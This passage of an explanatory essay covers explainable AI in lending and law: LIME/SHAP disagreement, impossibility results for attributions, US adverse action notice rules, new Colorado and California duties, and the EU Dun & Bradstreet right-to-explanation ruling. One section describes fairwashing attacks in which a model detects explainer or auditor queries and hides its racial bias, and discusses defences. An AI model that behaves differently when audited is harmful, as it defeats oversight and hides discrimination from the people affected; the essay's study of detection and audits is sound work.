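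Counterfactuals can also hide bias. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that double the income would have secured the loan, and not mention that belonging to the favoured group would have done so too. Both statements could be true, so checking the one the applicant received would not reveal the bias.

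### Methods that disagree

Different methods can rank the same inputs differently even when nobody is cheating. LIME's weights for the lender's formula put income (2) ahead of months at the current address (0.5), while SHAP's contributions put the months (−18) ahead of income (−10). Neither is wrong, because LIME measures the effect of one more unit of each input, while SHAP measures the effect of the applicant's distance from the average. A lender that gives people only their top two reasons could choose the list it preferred.

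With a black box, it is harder to tell whether two explanations answer different questions or one of them is mistaken. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen explanations disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

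The researchers then compared six methods on a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk ratings from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was stronger in the German credit data, which have 20 inputs. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, however, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

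Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to researchers and engineers, and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on the subject and sorted the measures they found into 41 groups. Part of the difficulty is that checking an explanation properly requires knowing how the model reached its output, which is what people need the explanation for.

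*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but methods can agree and still be misleading.

A single method can also give very different explanations to two nearly identical people with the same result, as Leonelli (2026) points out in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*. Leonelli considers this worse than no explanation for an institution that has to treat like cases alike, because it creates a false impression of openness. Leonelli also argues that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, and that the institution can abandon this approximation without changing its decision.

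### What an attribution can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models, an attribution gives no general basis for inferring what would happen if an input changed. People naturally make this inference. For example, if income contributed −10, they expect a higher income to help.

SHAP can fail to show how a change in income would affect an applicant's score. Under the lender's formula, the refused applicant gets 70 points for her income and the average applicant gets 80, so income contributes −10. Suppose the lender replaces "2 × income" with a curve. The SHAP contribution stays at −10 for any curve that gives 70 points at an income of 35 and averages 80 points across all applicants. That curve could rise steadily, or it could dip just above 35 and climb steeply later, so that a small pay rise would lower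 her score.

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. First, the contributions add up to the gap between the model's output for a person and its average output. Second, if the model adds together a separate function of each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties, but the theorem does not cover LIME.

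Imagine someone who uses a SHAP value to judge whether the score near one applicant rises or falls with income. Let specificity be the chance of recognising a model in which it rises, and sensitivity the chance of recognising one in which it falls, and measure each on the model where the person does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit, so the SHAP value cannot guarantee anything better than a guess. The proof assumes that some of the comparison group have values of the input outside the range in question, and that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a different, piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and attributions describe linear models correctly.

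This is a worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for the models that companies actually train. To test this, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but nobody could have known in advance which.

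*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) sets a weaker requirement, which even honest explanations often fail to meet. The applicant knows her result and perhaps what type of model the lender uses. Many models of that type would have given her the same result. An explanation is informative if it rules out some of the ways those models could treat other people. More exactly, there must be a positive probability that, on a random sample of people, the models that fit both her result and the explanation can produce fewer patterns of results than the models that fit her result alone.

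Whether an explanation passes depends on the type of model:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the model's slope at one point) | all differentiable functions; all polynomials | functions whose slope has a limit and cannot change abruptly; polynomials with limits on their degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees, one per input | decision trees with a limit on their depth |
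| Anchor (a rule that most similar cases follow) | decision trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | decision trees with a limit on their depth; any decision tree, if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions | decision trees with a limit on their depth; functions with a limit on how fast they change, if the applicant also learns the counterfactual's score |
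| Closest possible counterfactual | none of the types studied | decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The negative results all arise because a sufficiently flexible model can change in a tiny region to fit any explanation and still treat everyone in the sample exactly as before. For the same reason, collecting explanations from more applicants does not help, however many there are. The closest possible counterfactual avoids this problem because it guarantees that no smaller change would have altered the decision, which reveals how the model treats everyone in the area around the applicant. But companies use software that searches for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

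These results give some support to Rudin's case for interpretable models, since explanations become informative when models are simple. A person who knows that the lender uses a three-level decision tree might as well ask to see the tree. But a neural network can have a limit on how fast its score changes and still be far too complex to read, so a lender could keep its network, publish the limit, and make its explanations more informative. Günther and colleagues stress that passing their test is only a minimum requirement, and that an informative explanation may still have no practical use.

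Their test is strict in counting only what an explanation rules out with certainty. An explanation could fail it and still make some models much more likely than others. For SHAP, though, the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues give little reason to rely on that.

### Defences, audits and debugging

The attack on LIME and SHAP works only if the detector can tell artificial cases from real ones. When Slack and colleagues weakened the detector, both methods ranked race first again. Methods that create more realistic cases should therefore be harder to fool. Using more than one method may also help, since the models that fooled LIME did not fool SHAP. However, models built to fool SHAP sometimes fooled LIME too. Changing LIME's settings made no difference.

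Newer work uses the same attack as a benchmark. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) presents an explanation method intended to withstand the attack and tests it on the original three datasets. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack on the COMPAS and German credit data to test whether measures of explanation quality can expose it. An auditor can also check whether a surrogate's imitation is much less accurate for one group than for another, which may be a sign of fairwashing. But every imperfect surrogate shows some difference, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that no check can completely eliminate fairwashing.

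Auditors can find this kind of bias much more easily if they can see more than explanations. Reading the disguised COMPAS model's code would reveal the rule about race and the detector next to it. Auditors who had only a list of its decisions and the defendants' race would still see that it rated almost all the African American defendants as high risk and very few others. This comparison uses only real cases, so the detector would not trigger the disguise.

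Auditors can also query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 queries would be enough to check whether a model's output responds to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and a better than 90 percent chance of detecting a model that does respond. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. It also assumes that auditors see the same outputs the model would produce in real use, but a company that can recognise LIME's queries might also recognise an auditor's and answer them differently. Auditors would be safer testing the system that makes the real decisions, using realistic files.

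Group comparisons can also be manipulated if the company supplies the scores. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes new attacks that subtly alter a model's outputs, distorting both standard fairness measures and SHAP's attributions. An auditor should therefore collect decisions from the people who received them or from the institution's case files, rather than rely on a table the company prepared for the audit.

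Explanations have a better record in debugging, where developers want to find their own mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor in its predictions. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

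In another test, a model that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was 94 percent accurate on its test data but only 57 percent accurate on real websites. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. People with no training in machine learning used the explanations to choose words to delete. After three rounds of deletions, which took about 11 minutes in total for each model, the retrained models did much better on the websites. A misleading explanation would have done little harm here, because they could retrain the model to see whether deleting a word helped. A refused applicant who receives the same kind of explanation cannot retrain the lender's model to check it.

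## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain their refusals decades before LIME and SHAP existed. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating against women, and later extended it to cover race, religion, age and other characteristics. In 1976, Congress also required lenders to give reasons to people they turn down. Lenders do this in an adverse action notice, which they must also give existing customers when the lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

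The details are in Regulation B, which implements the act, and in *Comment for 1002.9*, an official commentary on the regulation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for it.

### What the notice must contain

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and it must include a standard statement about the law against discrimination. It cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score, so a letter saying only that she scored 52 and needed 60 would break the rules.

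Regulation B does not fix the number of reasons a lender must give for refusing credit, but according to its commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender cannot leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. For example, the CFPB says that a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was a principal reason, even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear.

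The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. Most people could guess that, but if the reason were the age of their car, they would find it harder to guess whether the car was too old, which might suggest a lack of money, or too new, which might suggest a large debt. The lender also doesn't have to justify using the age of a car at all.

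When a lender uses both a credit score and a loan officer's judgment, its reasons for refusing credit must come from the stage the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage but the officer refuses her, the lender must give the officer's reasons. If her score falls in a grey area and the officer then reviews her application and refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages.

Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that uses a credit score to refuse someone must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of inquiries about the person's credit. The lender must still give its own reasons for the refusal. For example, high card balances might have lowered an applicant's score, while the lender refused the loan because of a low income.

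### Two comparison groups

The commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and picks the factors where she falls furthest below it. The lender can use the average for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

Suppose that the people who barely passed have an average income of 38, one missed payment and 28 months at their address, which gives them a score of 60. The refused applicant's points compare with the two averages like this:

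| Factor | Her points | All applicants | Difference | Barely passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 70 | 80 | −10 | 76 | −6 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −6 | −24 | −30 | 0 |
| Months at current address | 12 | 30 | −18 | 14 | −2 |
| Total | 52 | 104 | −52 | 60 | −8 |

The two methods rank the factors in opposite orders. When the refused applicant is compared with all applicants, missed payments come first and income last, and the differences equal the SHAP contributions calculated earlier. When the comparison is with applicants who barely passed, income comes first and missed payments drop out, because those applicants had missed a payment too. The lender could send either letter about the same refusal and comply with Regulation B. The rule against omitting a principal reason doesn't exclude either letter, because which reasons are principal depends on the comparison group.

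The comparison with people who barely passed is more helpful for recourse. The 8 points in the last column are exactly the points she lacked, so she would get the loan if she matched that group's income and time at the address. But if the missed payment is a clerical error, only the comparison with all applicants points her to it.

Calling either factor *the* reason for the refusal is therefore misleading. The earlier counterfactuals showed that changing any one of the three factors would have been enough to reverse the refusal, so the formula alone does not make one of them the main reason. The ranking also depends on whom the lender compares her with, and the commentary does not require the lender to tell her who that is.

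Under the commentary, lenders may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either of these two. A lender that wanted fewer disputes might prefer a method that usually lists income first, since people are less likely to contest their own salary than a missed payment. A lender with a points table could avoid the problem by printing the applicant's points for every factor next to the pass mark, but Regulation B doesn't require this.

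### Complex models and the withdrawn guidance

Both methods depend on each factor having its own points, as it does in a points table. A neural network has no separate score for a factor such as income, so a lender that uses one has to estimate each factor's contribution with a post-hoc method such as SHAP.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. In a footnote, it added that lenders had to be able to validate the accuracy of post-hoc explanations, because these only approximate a model, and warned that this might be impossible with less interpretable models.

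This came close to Rudin's case for interpretable models, but a lender could still use a black box if it could show that its explanations were accurate. That may be easier for a notice than for other uses of SHAP. A notice only has to identify the factors that lowered the score most relative to a comparison group, and a carefully calculated SHAP value arguably does that. It doesn't have to show whether a higher income would help, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a SHAP value cannot guarantee a correct answer to that question. An applicant who reads the list as advice could therefore be misled.

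Regulation B comes with sample forms that include a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. In a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders not to rely on the checklist when its reasons did not accurately describe their own. The law firm Venable (2023) quotes the example of a lender that considers references only from banks and similar institutions. That lender should write "insufficient bank references" instead of the form's "insufficient credit references". Such differences matter more with complex models, which may use data that nobody had in mind when writing the checklist.

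The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In the notice, published in the Federal Register (2025), the agency explained that it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was also cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require. It complained that many of its past documents had gone beyond the law, but did not give either circular as an example. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

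The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the act and Regulation B. Lenders that use black-box models must still give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors they scored. However, the explicit warning about post-hoc explanations no longer applies, the commentary on notices has no equivalent, and lenders have less reason to expect the CFPB to check.

### Notices and discrimination

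Congress hoped that lenders would discriminate less if they had to give reasons for refusing credit. It also expected applicants to use the reasons to improve their credit or correct mistakes, and thought that the notices would increase competition between lenders.

The first hope is plausible for a bank manager who does not want to lend to women. The manager would have to write down another reason, and an investigator could compare it with the files of men who got loans. The hope is less plausible for a scoring formula, which can produce a true and neutral-sounding reason every time. In the earlier example of a gap in approval rates between settled residents and recent immigrants, many refused immigrants could receive notices that accurately listed "length of residence".

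Regulation B used to have a rule for such cases, the effects test. A neutral practice that harmed a protected group more than others could count as discrimination even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender then had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need and that no less unequal practice could reasonably meet it as well. The effects test could therefore make the lender justify its practice, beyond the explanation that the notice gave individuals.

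The CFPB has now removed that test. Its final rule of 22 April 2026 took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Under the new wording, a neutral factor is a problem only if it acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or harm a group.

The agency argues that the text of the act never supported the effects test. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modelled the act on employment law that included the test, and that regulators and courts accepted the test for 50 years. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. People can still bring effects-test claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans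 under some state laws.

NCLC notes that the new rule does not change adverse action notices. Suppose that most of the recent immigrants came from the same country, so that the gap followed national origin, which the act protects. An immigrant refused a car loan would still be entitled to be told that the reason was "length of residence", but could no longer use Regulation B to demand that the lender justify using that factor, unless there was evidence of intent.

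More therefore depends on what individuals can do with a notice. To support its claims about the benefits of notices, the CFPB circular cites a 1976 Senate report and two appeals court rulings. These sources explain what Congress wanted, but they don't measure how many recipients understand a notice, find an error or go on to get credit. The Senate report accompanied the proposal, so it could contain only predictions about the effects. The commentary's advice to give no more than four reasons is also a judgment about what will help people, and the commentary cites no test of it.

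Edwards and Veale warned that few people use their rights to information, but an applicant does not have to ask when the lender includes its reasons in the refusal letter. However, a few short phrases without amounts or directions give her little to work with. She could probably recognise a listed missed payment that never happened, but she could not tell from "income" that earning another 4,000 would have been enough.

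### New duties in Colorado and California

Both states have new rules on automated decisions that start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them in *A view from DC*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Colorado's rules are in *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which replaced a broader 2024 law that never took effect. When the governor signed the bill in May, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) noted that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI might delay the new law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date.

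| | Federal credit notice | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main areas | Credit | Lending, jobs, housing, education, health care, insurance, essential public services | Lending, jobs, housing, education, health care |
| Role of the software | Irrelevant | It must materially influence the decision | It must substantially replace human decision-making |
| What a refused person can learn | The principal reasons | The software's role and, on request, its name, its developer and the types and sources of data | On request, how the system used their data and what output it produced |
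| Human review | Not part of the duty | On request, where commercially reasonable | An opt-out or an appeal to a person, with exceptions |

Colorado's statute demands less than the federal duty from 1976 on giving reasons, because it does not expressly require companies to explain why they reached a decision. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a company must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language, but the statute doesn't call for a list of the factors that counted against the person. A rejected job applicant might learn that a ranking program placed them too low, and who made the program, but not what lowered their rank. Anyone who reviews the decision, however, must have access to the principal factors behind the software's output.

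The Colorado law does more for people who want to challenge a decision. The refused loan applicant could ask how to obtain and correct her data, so she could discover the false missed payment even if her notice mentioned only income. She could also ask for a review by a trained person who could overturn the refusal and who must consider the available evidence rather than default to the software's output. She could not insist on correcting a score or prediction itself.

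These rights have limits. A company can withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it is withholding something, so the secrecy that Loomis faced with COMPAS could continue. Individuals cannot sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. From 2028 the attorney general must report the number of enforcement actions each year, but those figures will not measure whether the disclosures help anyone.

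A lender can use its federal notice to meet Colorado's disclosure duty only if the notice also satisfies the state's requirements. A list of reasons alone would not be enough, because it leaves out the software's role and the applicant's new rights. The lender could add this information to the same letter instead of sending a second one.

The attorney general has to settle further details in rules due by 1 January, which were still an interim draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer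 Compliance Window* reported concerns from banking and other industry groups about conflicts with existing laws. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted stronger rules.

California's rules apply to fewer companies. They cover a business only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing that information. They also do not apply if a person who knows how to interpret the software's output reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's rules would still cover the same decision if the output made a real difference to it.

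Where California's rules apply, people can ask how the system processed their information to produce its output, including the parameters and the output. The refused applicant might then see her score of 52 and the 30 points she lost for the missed payment, which is more than either of the other laws guarantees. But if a loan officer properly reviewed each score, the applicant would lose this right and have to rely on the federal list of reasons.

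## The Austrian credit score case: the right to an explanation in EU law

The European Union's highest court recognised a right to an explanation of automated decisions in a case about a mobile phone contract worth 10 euros a month. An Austrian phone company turned down a customer, called CK in court documents, because an automated assessment rated her finances as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that rates people's creditworthiness, provided the assessment.

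D&B gave CK a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the Court of Justice's ruling in her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that score showed very good credit standing, which could hardly explain the refusal. CK therefore had reason to doubt that D&B had shown her the assessment behind the decision, whereas Loomis had at least seen the same COMPAS scores as his judge.

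The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to disclose how it had assessed CK. D&B objected that it would have to reveal a trade secret, and in October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the law. The City of Vienna had to enforce that judgment but rejected CK's application on the ground that D&B had already disclosed enough, although D&B had added nothing since the judgment. CK challenged the refusal before Vienna's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), which asked the Court of Justice what a company must disclose in such a case and whether the person assessed must be able to check it.

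### A right that the text does not name

The case depended on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22(1) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, express a point of view and contest the decision.

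Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the data that organisations hold about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), an organisation must also tell them whether it makes automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22 and, "at least in those cases", give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". It must also explain what the processing means for them and what consequences it expects.

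Neither article mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Those words appear only in Recital 71, a paragraph of the introduction that helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) traces a long academic dispute to this placement. Sceptics thought that Article 15 promised only a general description of a system. Others replied that people cannot contest a decision they do not understand, so the right to contest would be worth little without a right to an explanation. France and Hungary avoided the problem by writing an explicit right to an explanation into their national laws.

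On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice sided with the second group, for much the same reason. It held that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers how the automated process works and the result it produced. The phone company had made the final decision, but the right still applied to D&B because of a 2023 ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. In that case, the court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it.

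### What D&B had to explain

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had concluded that D&B must disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value CK received for each factor;
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same points.

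The expert also wanted a list of the scores that D&B had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With the list, she could have tested whether D&B had used the formula it showed her.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which data the company used and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far a change in those data would have led to a different result.

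The lender with the points formula could meet this standard in a short letter. The letter would list the applicant's income of 35, her one missed payment and her 24 months at the same address, give the points for each, and state that she would have passed without the missed payment. It could also include the formula and still be easy to follow, because the formula has only three terms. A bank with a neural network would have to give an explanation much simpler than its model, and the applicant could not tell whether that explanation accurately reflected the model.

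Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, worry that the ruling harms people by protecting them from complexity. They read it as denying CK access to the formula. Even if the formula means nothing to her, an expert working for her might be able to make it readable or find a mistake. The court said only that the "mere communication" of a formula is insufficient, which leaves open whether a company may sometimes have to hand one over. But the worry is fair in practice, because a company that has supplied a clear explanation can now argue that it has done its duty.

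D&B also could not refuse an explanation just by claiming secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or protected data about other people, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice found that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

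This arrangement goes further than the one in Wisconsin, where the judges decided Loomis's case without learning how COMPAS worked. An Austrian court can examine the formula and the other customers' scores, even if CK never sees them. That is probably the best available answer to her original problem, since she could not tell from a letter alone whether D&B was telling the truth. It requires an authority with the time and skill to check.

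### What Austrian authorities and courts have done since

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court, so the Vienna court had to decide what D&B must hand over.

Austria's data protection authority acted within two weeks. In a letter to the trade association for financial service providers, dated 11 March 2025, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) told credit bureaus to expect a high standard. A general description of their scoring would probably not be enough, because the explanation has to deal with the person's own case. Bureaus that claim a trade secret might have to show it to the authority. The letter warned that the authority would apply the ruling immediately and could fine companies that did not give people the information they were entitled to. (Breaking Article 22 can also lead to a fine, as Uber found in 2026.)

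The courts have since narrowed the group of people who can ask for an explanation. In April 2021 a man requested his data from an Austrian credit bureau. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier, and its system could automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments to customers with low scores. In November 2025 the Federal Administrative Court held that the bureau owed him an explanation, because the score was a decisive factor in how such companies treated their customers.

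On 11 June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that judgment because the lower court had not established that the mail-order company had made any particular decision about the man, or how such a decision had affected him. Article 15(1)(h) does not apply merely because a score might have influenced a decision, as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof had already held in December 2025.

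Under the Austrian rulings, a person has to show that an automated decision took place before getting the information that would help to show it. CK could do this easily because the phone company told her why it had refused her. But if an online shop offers someone fewer ways to pay without telling them, they might never find out that a score was involved. The words "at least in those cases" in Article 15 could support a more generous reading, since they make Article 22 decisions the minimum.

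### Counterfactual explanations

The court's suggestion about changes in the data closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. To generate one, software looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would reverse the decision:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

Here x is the person's actual data and x′ is the altered version. The software only has to run the model on many altered versions, so it works with black-box models. The result is an ordinary sentence that most people can understand.

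The refused applicant, who scored 52 and needed 60, could have passed with any one of three changes. Which change is smallest depends on how the lender compares thousands of euros with months and missed payments. A common solution is to divide each change by how much applicants typically differ on that factor. The table does this for two imaginary groups, assuming that applicants in both typically differ by one missed payment.

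| Change | New score | Distance if applicants typically differ by 10 in income and 30 months at their address | Distance if they typically differ by 5 in income and 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 39 instead of 35 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 40 months at the address instead of 24 | 60 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| No missed payment | 82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first group the software's explanation would mention her income, and in the second her address. Neither would mention the missed payment. The omission hardly matters for recourse, but if the missed payment is a clerical error, a search for the smallest change would leave out the one counterfactual that could alert her to the error.

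Some programs return several different counterfactuals, which improves her chances. The lender could still choose the ones it preferred, so Langenbucher and Bauer propose that a neutral body, probably a public one, examine the model and write standardised explanations on request.

D&B calculated CK's score, but the phone company presumably decided which scores were too low. A credit bureau can tell someone how different data would have changed their score, but it cannot say whether they would then have received the contract unless it also knows the company's cutoff.

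### Errors somewhere nearby

Even a well-chosen counterfactual may be weak evidence that a decision was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what a person would have to show before a decision-maker should accept their challenge. They judge each decision by the decision-maker's own standard. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay, but it accepts a certain level of risk because it cannot know who will.

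Suppose that a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions about each applicant:

- the decision the bank would make if it knew whether she would repay;
- the decision it would make if it knew the true share of people with her record who repay;
- the decision it actually makes, using its model's estimate of that share and the data in its files.

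If the actual decision differs from either of the others, she has grounds to have it reversed. The table shows what each kind of evidence can establish, from the strongest grounds to the weakest.

| What the evidence establishes | What may still be true | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Taking everything known about her into account, the bank should have approved her | She may fail to repay because of later bad luck | Facts that the model did not consider |
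| Her true record deserved approval | She may still fail to repay | Wrong data; disagreement between equally good models |
| The model decides wrongly about her or someone similar | Her own refusal may be correct | Counterfactuals and anchors, combined with common sense |
| The model's estimate is wrong for her or someone similar | Every decision nearby may be correct | LIME, combined with common sense |

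Explanations appear only in the bottom two rows. They also have to be combined with common sense, because an explanation describes what the model does and cannot show by itself that the model is mistaken. Selbst and Barocas had suggested that people could spot mistakes by comparing explanations with their own intuitions about what makes sense. Freiesleben and colleagues test that idea with three intuitions, assuming each one is right.

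One principle is that nearly identical people should get the same decision. Imagine that the bank refuses an applicant with an income of €35,000, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved her with €35,010. If ten euros should make no difference, one of the two decisions must be wrong. But the wrong one could be the approval. If neither income is enough, the bank was right to refuse her.

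Another is that a higher income should never hurt. If LIME gives income a negative weight, the model seems to violate this. That conclusion holds only if LIME's average squared error in approximating the model is smaller than the variance of income's contribution to the approximation. Even then, she has shown only that the model made a bad estimate. The model might put her chance of repaying at 60 percent and lower it to 55 percent after a pay rise. At least one of those figures is wrong, but if the true figures are also below 80 percent, she would still be refused.

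The third intuition is that certain facts are enough to justify a decision. An anchor is a rule that the model follows for almost everyone similar to the applicant, such as "refuse anyone with a missed payment". Suppose an income above 38,000 should be enough for approval. If similar people who have missed a payment and earn more than 38,000 outnumber the exceptions to the anchor, the model must wrongly refuse at least one of them. This does not help an applicant who earns 35,000.

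Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that explanations of these kinds cannot justify overturning a decision, because most models make mistakes somewhere. The proofs support that conclusion, but they show only what follows with certainty. A strange explanation might still make it much more likely that the model erred in the applicant's own case, which could be a good reason to look at the file again.

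### A limited defence of counterfactuals

Huang and Grote set a lower standard, under which a decision is contestable if a person has evidence that should trigger a review, even if that evidence isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. A counterfactual that points to an error in a nearby case could meet this standard, provided it suggests a serious possibility of error in the person's own case.

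They also discuss a kind of complaint that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Suppose that a rejected job applicant learns, "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." Even if this statement were perfectly faithful to an accurate model, it would give the applicant good grounds to demand a new decision, because the employer may not use race in this way. This single counterfactual is powerful evidence whether or not a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have led to an interview.

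An employer is unlikely to volunteer such a statement, and the applicant would have to know which ones to ask for. A model might reject a white woman and a black man with a certain record but accept a white man with the same record. Checking race and sex separately would miss this, so someone has to test the combination as well. Two characteristics give three combinations to check, and ten give 1,023, even if each characteristic has only two values.

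Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find errors in an applicant's data, because a bank cannot know which counterfactual would alert the applicant to the mistake. Huang and Grote would have the bank show people their records and ask whether the data is correct.

They therefore defend counterfactuals only with qualifications. They want a case worker who knows the system and has seen earlier disputes to help people put what-if questions to the model. They would limit the number of questions because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. These measures cost money, which weakens the usual argument that counterfactuals are a cheap way to explain black boxes.

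### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Wrong data is the simplest of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend instead. If the refused applicant can prove that she never missed a payment, and the formula gives her 82 points with the corrected record, the lender has little reason left to refuse her. It could reply that the formula is unreliable, but then it should not use the formula for anyone. To make this argument, she needs to see the data in her file and be able to rerun the model with the correct values.

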